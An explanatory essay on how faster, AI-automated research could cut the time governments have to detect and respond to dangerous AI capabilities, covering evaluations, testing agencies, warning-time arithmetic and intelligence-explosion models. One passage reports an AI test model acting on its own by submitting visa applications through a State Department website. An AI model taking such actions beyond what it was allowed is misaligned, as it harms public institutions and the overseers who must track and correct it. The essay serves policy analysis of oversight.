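# How faster AI progress could shorten governments' time to detect dangerous capabilities

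## What do governments need to detect, and how do they find out?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable harm on a large scale. Governments worry most about skill at breaking into computer systems and the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Officials want to know about such an ability while there is still time to patch software, restrict access to the model or prepare for an attack. How much time they get depends in part on how fast AI improves. Progress could speed up if AI systems come to do much of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, which researchers call AI research automation. A dangerous capability might arrive before public testers have examined the model, or after they have examined it but before anyone in government has acted.

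Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments start from behind because they do not build these models themselves. In testimony for the research institute RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. In that scenario, officials learn of the capability from the company's announcement.

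### How anyone knows what a model can do

Testers have to set a model tasks to find out what it can do, because its abilities can't be read from its code. A structured test of this kind is called a capability evaluation. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government testing centre and released in October 2026. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The aim is to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models were generally right about half the time, and that the best reached about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Their accuracy is evidence of what they know,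 and their willingness to answer is evidence of how well their safeguards work, but neither shows that a novice with a model could make anything in a laboratory.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get the most from a model. For example, a model that fails to break into a practice network when simply asked might succeed with a command line, several hours and ten attempts. Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses every hacking request looks harmless on a hacking test. Developers therefore often give US government testers a version with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute. Even so, an evaluation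 shows only the minimum that a model can do.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government names in advance as calling for stronger safeguards or other action. A common threshold in biology is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models were dangerous.

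Developers often use a model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, before they release it. Engineers might spend months using a new model to write code and run experiments while outsiders know only its predecessor. The release date is therefore a poor guide to when a capability first existed.

### The public bodies that test models

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. It also studies safeguards against those capabilities. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from developers or evaluate models itself.

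In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST in the Commerce Department, evaluates commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, and had just added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that those earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

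The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, and it is in poor shape. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Similarly, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report, also from an anonymous official, of a plan to move three senior staff. Closer contact with the White House could shorten the path from a test result to a decision. It could also let political considerations influence the result, which outsiders would have trouble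 detecting without published reports.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, has a narrower job and more authority. President Trump assigned the job on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The tests do not cover biology or chemistry. Developers cannot opt out of the assessment and may never learn the outcome, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. They may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. But the order does not require companies to hand over unreleased models, so the NSA may have authority to assess a model it has no means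 of examining. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### From a capability to a response

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a model becomes able to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a program that exploits it. Six things then have to happen before the public is any safer.

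1. The capability arises in training. Nobody has to aim for it, since skill at attacking software can come along with skill at writing it. The developer controls this step and may not notice what it has produced. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so there may be no single day on which the ability appears.
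2. Someone tests for it. The developer usually goes first because it holds the model. In Britain and the United States, government testers can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them in.
3. The developer understands the result. A model may have solved an exercise whose answer was already online, or it may be able to do the same against a well-defended network. Company staff work out which, and they judge whether the model has crossed the company's own threshold.
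4. The government learns of it. The developer controls the quickest routes, which are to report the result or to grant access. Failing that, officials depend on their own tests of the released model, on the press, or on an attack.
5. Officials decide what to do. Here the government is in charge, though with limited means. The June order expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, so US officials who dislike what they find cannot use it to block a release. They also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.
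6. Measures take effect. Control now scatters. The developer can restrict access, the software's maker has to write a patch, and every hospital, bank and utility that runs the software has to install it. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, again in voluntary collaboration with industry.

The detection lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when the government learns of it. The response time is how long it then takes for measures to take effect. Developers control nearly everything that determines the detection lag, while the response time depends on officials and many organisations that don't train models.

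A case from October 2026 gives dates for the fourth step, although it concerns an incident rather than a newly discovered capability. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8, more than four months after the first application and at least five weeks after the rest. A State Department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had compromised no agency systems. It is unclear how much of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed the applications.

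The White House responded by calling notification mandatory for all AI companies, but stated no penalty for failing to notify. Aydogan describes the duty as covering security incidents, so a developer would seem not to have to report an alarming score on a hacking test if no breach occurred.

### Capability, access and harm

A capability can exist long before attackers have access to it, and they can have access long before any harm occurs, though public discussion often treats all three as one event. While the model in the invented case runs only on its developer's servers, the capability exists but criminals gain nothing from it. Attackers get access if the company releases the model with safeguards they can get around, if someone steals the trained parameters, or if another company publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters,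 so nobody can undo its release. Harm also requires a person with a motive and some competence, and a target that has not installed the patch.

DualChem's scores are evidence only about whether a capability exists. Bengio and colleagues also cite security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. This is evidence that such groups have access to the tools and make some use of them, but it does not settle how much damage they would have done without AI.

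The visa applications do not fit the sequence, because the model itself acted on a government website and no outside attacker needed access to it. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, can cause an incident before they are released. A government that watches only for the release of dangerous models will miss such an incident.

The useful time for defenders to prepare for deliberate misuse is after a dangerous capability exists but before attackers have access to it. Faster AI progress could eliminate that time.

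### The worry about automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) argues that if AI agents take over AI research, catastrophic capabilities could improve at an accelerating rate. Governments might then fail to recognise emerging threats in weapon development and cyberattack, intervene late, and miss the chance to build defences or coordinate with other countries.

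The paper grew out of a two-day workshop that the Safe AI Forum organised for 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. Its authors include researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China and at Redwood Research, an American AI safety group. The participants broadly agreed on how the risks could arise, and on two thresholds and four recommendations. Their agreement reflects what a mixed group of specialists found plausible rather than any measurement.

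Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A company has crossed it if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. By then, the authors say, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing the company's computing power.

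Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities. It has four parts:

- The agents can improve themselves or other systems quickly, for example within a year.
- The resulting capabilities would suffice to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The process needs less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training at the time.
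- It needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The paper labels the third condition "little compute", but a system could cross Threshold Two and still need the resources of a very large company or a state. Before a system crosses that threshold, the paper recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks, including those they observe in internally deployed agents, and secure their software against theft. It estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

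They call the underlying problem adaptation lag, meaning that safety measures and governance trail behind fast-changing capabilities. Developers may struggle to test and install new protections in time. They also noted that the US and UK institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking models in internal use. NIST's later count of evaluations on unreleased models shows that testers do reach some systems the public has never seen, but testing such a model once falls far short of tracking the ones a company uses for its own research.

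The authors write that increasing automation is unlikely to surprise developers, because a company can track how much code its agents produce and ask its staff how useful the agents are. Government officials don't have this information unless someone gives it to them.

Clymer and colleagues describe two paths to rapid improvement, both of which they call speculative. In one, agents improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving algorithms. In the other, a model generates training data, learns from it and then generates better data. The researchers say they are highly uncertain whether either path would produce rapid gains, and that AI may never cross Threshold Two if software alone does not bring cheap improvement. They propose no specific metric for that threshold, and they offer both thresholds as aids to communication rather than triggers for action.

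Adaptation lag can occur even if neither path works. The authors considered it arguably a problem already in 2025, well before anyone claimed that AI had crossed Threshold Two. Automated research would make an existing delay more harmful, and how much more depends on how much progress speeds up.

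## How does faster progress leave less warning?

A short calculation shows how much a speed-up matters. It needs a single measure of a dangerous capability, such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If the measure doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. Testers can recognise the first sign of danger at one level, and the danger arrives at a level R times higher. The warning time, W, is how long the measure takes to climb from the first level to the second. It gets there when 2^(W/D) equals R. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives:

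W = D × log2(R)

The logarithm counts doublings. If R is 8, the measure has to double three times, so the warning lasts three times D.

Governments use up part of that time before their measures protect anyone. Let L be the detection lag plus the response time, in months. The margin is what remains:

Margin = W − L

The measures take effect before the danger arrives if the margin is positive, and too late if it is negative. If progress doubles in speed, D and the warning, W, both halve. L stays the same unless institutions speed up too, so a positive margin shrinks by a larger proportion than W.

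### An illustrative case

In a hypothetical case, the first warning sign is a model that completes five-hour hacking tasks, and models become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, so R is 8. The government needs a total of six months to learn of the sign and respond, so L is 6.

| Doubling time (D) | Warning (W) | Margin (W − L) | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 18 months | about 1.7 times |
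| 4.7 months | 14.1 months | 8.1 months | about 2.4 times |
| 2 months | 6 months | 0 | 8 times |
| 0.47 months | 1.4 months | −4.6 months | nearly 7,000 times |

The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are successive estimates for hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In the last row, progress is ten times faster than that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider such a speed-up possible once AI does all AI research. The danger then arrives about six weeks after the first sign, and the government's measures take effect more than four months after that.

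The government's warning becomes too short well before progress is ten times faster. The break-even doubling time is L / log2(R), which is 2 months here. A speed-up of about 2.4 times is enough to shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to 2 months.

Six months is also quick for a government. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If L is 24 months, the minimum Clymer and colleagues allow for most safety practices, the break-even doubling time rises to 8 months, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months the response arrives almost ten months late. In this case, a government that begins drafting a law at the first sign would be too late even if automated research did not speed up progress. The speed-up matters most for responses that take a few months, such as restricting access to a model or organising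 a round of patches, because those would otherwise have arrived in time.

The same arithmetic caught health officials unprepared in March 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days when unchecked. Distancing measures typically took at least 9 days to show an effect in the case counts, and in that time cases could double three times, an eightfold increase. Roughly this happened in Britain after March 13, when the government told people with symptoms to isolate.

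Much of the early literature had put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days. Those figures implied that cases would grow 2.4- to 3.5-fold over the same nine days, less than half the real increase. Pellis and colleagues argue that the growth rate and the delay are often more useful for deciding when to act than the better-known reproduction number, which contains no information about time. Health officials had daily counts of cases and hospital admissions to correct their estimates, but no government has a comparable daily count for AI capabilities.

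### Could the response speed up as well?

If AI also made every part of the response ten times faster, L would fall from 6 months to 0.6. With a doubling time of 0.47 months, the margin would be small but positive, at about 0.8 months. Speeding everything up by the same factor shrinks the margin but doesn't change its sign.

A partial speed-up helps much less. If half of the six-month process became ten times faster and the other half stayed the same, L would be 3.3 months, but the warning would last only 1.4 months. The slow half alone would take three months, so even reducing the fast half to zero would leave L longer than the warning.

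Whether AI speeds up attack more than defence depends on the threat. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that the two could keep pace in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, since both could move at the speed of AI systems. They are more worried about biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Their argument about cybersecurity applies better to finding flaws and writing patches than to installing them, since a hospital, for example, may have to take a system offline to install a patch.

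Official decisions may be slow in either field. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that human and institutional responses may not speed up as AI does. They add that time pressure could push officials into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, though it could also spur them to reform. An alarmed government can move faster than usual, but it would be imprudent to rely on it moving ten times faster, particularly where a decision involves a legislature or another country.

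The public may still be protected when the margin is negative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time needed to assess them and respond. It notes that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and that developers may delay deployment until further controls are ready. The calculation is about measures that someone still has to put in place, and a safeguard that is already working when the first sign appears has, in effect, an L of zero.

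### What happens between tests

The capability keeps growing between tests. If it doubles every D months and tests are T months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) from one test to the next. The last column of the table gives this factor for tests every six months. With a doubling time of 8 months, the second test finds a somewhat better model than the first, but with a doubling time of 0.47 months, the first result is out of date long before the second test.

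A sign that appears the day after a test can go unseen until the next test, T months later, which adds to the detection lag. A government that tests every six months and needs four months to act on what it finds can have an L as long as ten months. If R is 8 and the doubling time is 4.7 months, its worst-case margin is about four months.

If T is longer than W, testers may get no warning at all, because the measure can be below the first sign at one test and past the dangerous level at the next. In the fastest case in the table, testers would have to check models at least every six weeks to be sure of seeing the first sign before models reach the dangerous level, and they would still have almost no time to act.

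One way to get more warning is to trigger alerts at a lower level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose "alert thresholds" are meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. The developer says it may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The reviewers gave it 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. They objected that it does not define the buffer, and that some of its testing starts only after it notices a jump in capability, when the jump may already be too large for its safeguards.

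By the growth formula, such a buffer has to put the alarm at a level lower than the dangerous one by a factor of 2^(L/D) to cover both the wait for the next test and the response. With L at ten months, the factor is about 2.4 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 4.4 for 4.7 months, both of which are workable. For a doubling time of 0.47 months, it is about 2.5 million.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly proposes that a government-led effort to build very powerful AI keep a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. In the formula, this means choosing a larger R. Each doubling of R adds D months of warning, so the method works well while progress is slow. When D is 0.47 months, each doubling adds two weeks. To give six months of warning at that speed, the first sign would have to come at about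 one seven-thousandth of the dangerous level. In the invented case, where the dangerous level is a working week, nobody would recognise the first sign, because it would be a model able to do about 20 seconds of an expert's work.

When growth is fast, measuring more often works better than setting the alarm further from the danger level, and epidemic modelling gives some idea of the benefit. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak in which officials see case numbers either 14 days or 2 days late. The shorter delay cut total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. In this kind of system, delay limits performance even if the policy is better tuned. The percentages are specific to that epidemic model and do not carry over to AI.

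### When growth is uneven or the danger level is unknown

The formula assumes that D stays constant, but so far it hasn't. AISI estimated it at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. In the invented case, anyone who had planned on 24 months of warning would have had to reduce that to 14 three months later. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

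If progress accelerates during the warning period, W is even shorter, because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each of the next two takes half as long as the one before, the warning is 8.2 months instead of 14.1. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would pass any level within 9.4 months, and choosing a larger R would add almost no warning. Real progress would hit some limit first, but possibly not before reaching the dangerous level. If progress slows instead, the warning is longer.

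A sudden jump in capability shortens the time between the first sign of danger and the dangerous level. If capability normally doubles every D months, a jump by a factor of J shortens the warning by D × log2(J) months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold jump just after the first sign cuts the warning from 14.1 months to 4.7, which is less than the six months the government needs. A jump from below the first sign to above the dangerous level leaves no warning, however slow the average trend is.

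Some jumps in capabilities happen without a new product. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from later in the model's development, and it completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. A government that tests each named model only once, before its release, would miss this kind of gain.

The dangerous level is harder to estimate than the growth rate, and AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. If the dangerous level could be anywhere from 2 to 32 times the level at the first sign, a doubling time of 4.7 months would give between 4.7 and 23.5 months of warning. The warning time depends on the logarithm of this ratio, R, which somewhat limits the effect of an error, since halving R always shortens the warning by exactly one doubling time. But if the dangerous level is only one doubling above the first sign,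 halving R removes all of the warning.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that policy on dangerous capabilities assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, on the grounds that being caught unprepared is far worse than building testing capacity too early. This reasoning is convincing for testing capacity, which is cheap and stays useful if the danger comes late, but less so for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as keeping a useful model from the public for a year.

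The measure also has to track the dangerous capability. Some current rules use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide whether it needs closer risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it runs. The capability could then pass the dangerous level without any change in the official measure.

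Task-based measures understate ability in some ways and overstate it in others. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task in its time-horizon suite, which keeps results comparable but understates what the model could do with more. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, so success there overstates what the same model would achieve against a well-run company. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can hardly rise even if its ability does, and AISI's suite had almost reached that point by May 2026. An error that stays the same size over time barely affects an estimate of D, but it can put the estimated dangerous level far from the true one.

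Finally, someone has to recognise the first sign as a warning. If staff spend one doubling time arguing about whether a hacking test was realistic, they use up a third of the warning in the hypothetical case. R therefore depends partly on how weak a signal people are willing to take seriously. Acting on weaker signals gives more warning but also produces more false alarms.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

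Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For each kind of material, it estimates a "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA wrote that detection time, the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, should roughly match the conversion time. It then set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of enough material for a bomb.

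| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to states where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It may allow more time for detection in other states. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the same conversion times and describes detection time as an estimate of the time available for detection.

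The agency uses these goals to decide how often to inspect, so it derives T from W. An AI regulator that followed the same principle would base the interval between tests on the current doubling time, and would shorten it whenever progress sped up. The agency also assumes the worst about whatever it cannot see. Its conversion times are for a state that has already built the facilities it needs, rehearsed with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Similarly, an AI regulator would assume that an attacker already has the money, the targets and the accomplices, and lacks only the model.

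Even so, a detection goal equal to W leaves no time for a response. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found it puzzling that inspectors may take a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He also thought that both periods were far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state. The parts would be finished before the agency's staff could report to its board and the board could report to the UN Security Council. An AI regulator would need to fit the whole of L inside the warning.

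Unlike the pace of AI progress, conversion time hardly changes, because it depends on chemistry and metalworking. Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, which is within the agency's current range. An inspection schedule based on such a figure can last for decades, whereas AISI's doubling time changed by 40% in three months.

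Nuclear inspectors also have a definite quantity to look for. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out. Cochran and his colleagues wanted to lower those amounts by a factor of about eight, so the dangerous level is disputed, but both sides can weigh the material. AI testers have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous a capability is.

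When a state diverts material, inspectors with a legal right of entry can check for missing material by comparing the stock with the records. A thief who copies a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A dangerous capability can also arise during ordinary training, without anyone taking anything or breaking a rule.

Late detection is more tolerable in the nuclear case because a government may decide against building a bomb if it expects inspectors to catch it, even a few weeks too late. The risk of discovery might also deter an AI company from hiding a test result, but it cannot stop a capability from emerging in a model whose developer was not looking for it.

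## Could automated AI research speed up progress that much?

If AI progress became ten times faster, the government in the hypothetical case would act more than four months too late. Progress could speed up that much if AI systems helped to build better AI systems, which then helped even more with the next ones. If each round sped up the next, AI could compress years of progress into months or less, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Economists have a simple model of this feedback loop, but their data are too poor to show whether progress would accelerate or fade.

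### How the loop works

Suppose a developer has a model that can do every task of its research staff. The loop then has four steps.

1. The company runs many copies of the model as researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In tests of AI research skill, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading developers employ thousands.
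2. The copies improve the company's software, which here includes training methods, data and everything else that makes AI better without new chips.
3. The company uses these improvements to build a better model. If the new model needs half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many copies. If it is more capable, each copy does better work.
4. The company puts the new model to work on research, and the loop starts again.

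The estimate of 20 million copies assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models. If it cost 100 times as much, OpenAI could still run 200,000 copies.

Engineers have long used computers to design better ones without setting off explosive progress, because design tools help with only part of the job and people still do the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that automated research could differ because each advance would speed up a growing share of the work. They focus on software because a company can put a new model to work almost immediately, whereas new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

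### When would progress accelerate?

Every improvement also makes the next one harder to find, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

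Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because twice the efficiency allows twice as many copies. (If the software improves by making each copy smarter, the proportion is only an assumption, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable.) Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, where c is a constant:

Growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

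The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort.

- If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, for as long as r stays above 1.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades, even though AI does all the research.

Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. If r is below 1, a company that replaced thousands of researchers with millions of AI copies would see a burst of progress, which would then slow down. That burst could still be too fast for a government that needs six months to respond.

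Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses work in neighbouring fields. They warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

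The true value of r could be lower, because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements help only on large computers, and a loop with fixed computing power would gain less from them. The true value of r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

### A tenfold pace after 17 months

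Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of training. The growth rate is ten times higher after log2(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

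4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In the hypothetical case, the dangerous capability appears three doublings after the first sign. If that capability rose exactly in step with software quality, the length of the warning would depend on when the first sign appeared.

| Doublings since full automation | Months since full automation | Next doubling takes | Next three doublings take |
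|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 | 15.1 | 0.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 9 | 17.2 | 0.4 months | 0.9 months |

A government that needs six months to respond would have time to spare if the first sign appeared at the start. If the sign appeared three doublings later, the response would come too late, even though progress would be only a little more than twice as fast.

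The table only illustrates how quickly warning time could shrink, because software quality doesn't measure dangerous capability. In the model, A mostly stands for efficiency. A company that halves its training costs could spend less to train the same model, which would be no better at hacking.

The calculation also leaves out progress from growing computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from computing power and half from software. On that assumption, if software improved ten times as fast and computing power kept growing as before, AI as a whole would improve about 5.5 times as fast. This is still well above the 2.4-fold speed-up at which the government in the hypothetical case runs out of time.

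The 17-month figure depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months. If λ were 1 and r were 0.73, the low end of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, each doubling would take about 30% longer than the last and progress would never reach the tenfold pace.

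The pattern in the table cannot continue forever, because it would make software quality infinite after just under 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects some factor that the equation leaves out to become dominant before then.

### Computing power for experiments

The equation includes only one input to research, labour. But researchers also have to test their ideas on large computers, and millions of AI researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting for results.

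*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, that would suggest they can easily swap one for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, labour can largely make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, adding labour without more computing power helps less and less.

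In their basic version, Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave room for an explosion. In their other version, they assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require a field that accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

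The data can't show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The analysis also had to rely on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

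Small experiments could avoid the problem if their results carry over to large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

Even a real bottleneck might take effect too late to help governments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a common economic formula with an elasticity of about 0.8, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. Even a third of that speed-up would be too fast for the government in the hypothetical case. Scarce computing power would protect the government only if the elasticity were much closer to zero.

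### Data

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. The method needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, such as running a program, which can take seconds. It is harder to use in biology, where it may take weeks to find out whether an experiment worked.

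Some AI research is easy to check, so the feedback loop could speed it up without speeding up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the near term, and would show up in tasks such as software development and mathematics. That progress might later spill over into other fields, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

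This suggests that automated research would shorten governments' warning of cyberattack capabilities sooner than their warning of biological weapons capabilities. Hacking is similar to software development, and a tester or a model can often check immediately whether an attack on a practice network worked. Practical skill in a biology laboratory is much harder to check by computer.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

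People may have to keep doing some research tasks, such as choosing which questions are worth asking. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, and more work on one task could never make up for less on another, research would go only ten times as fast, because people would be spending all their time on the remaining 10%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the milder assumption that more work on some research tasks can partly make up for less work on others. In its model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited computing power multiplies research capacity by at most about 6. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters a great deal, but progress can become very fast before AI can do every task.

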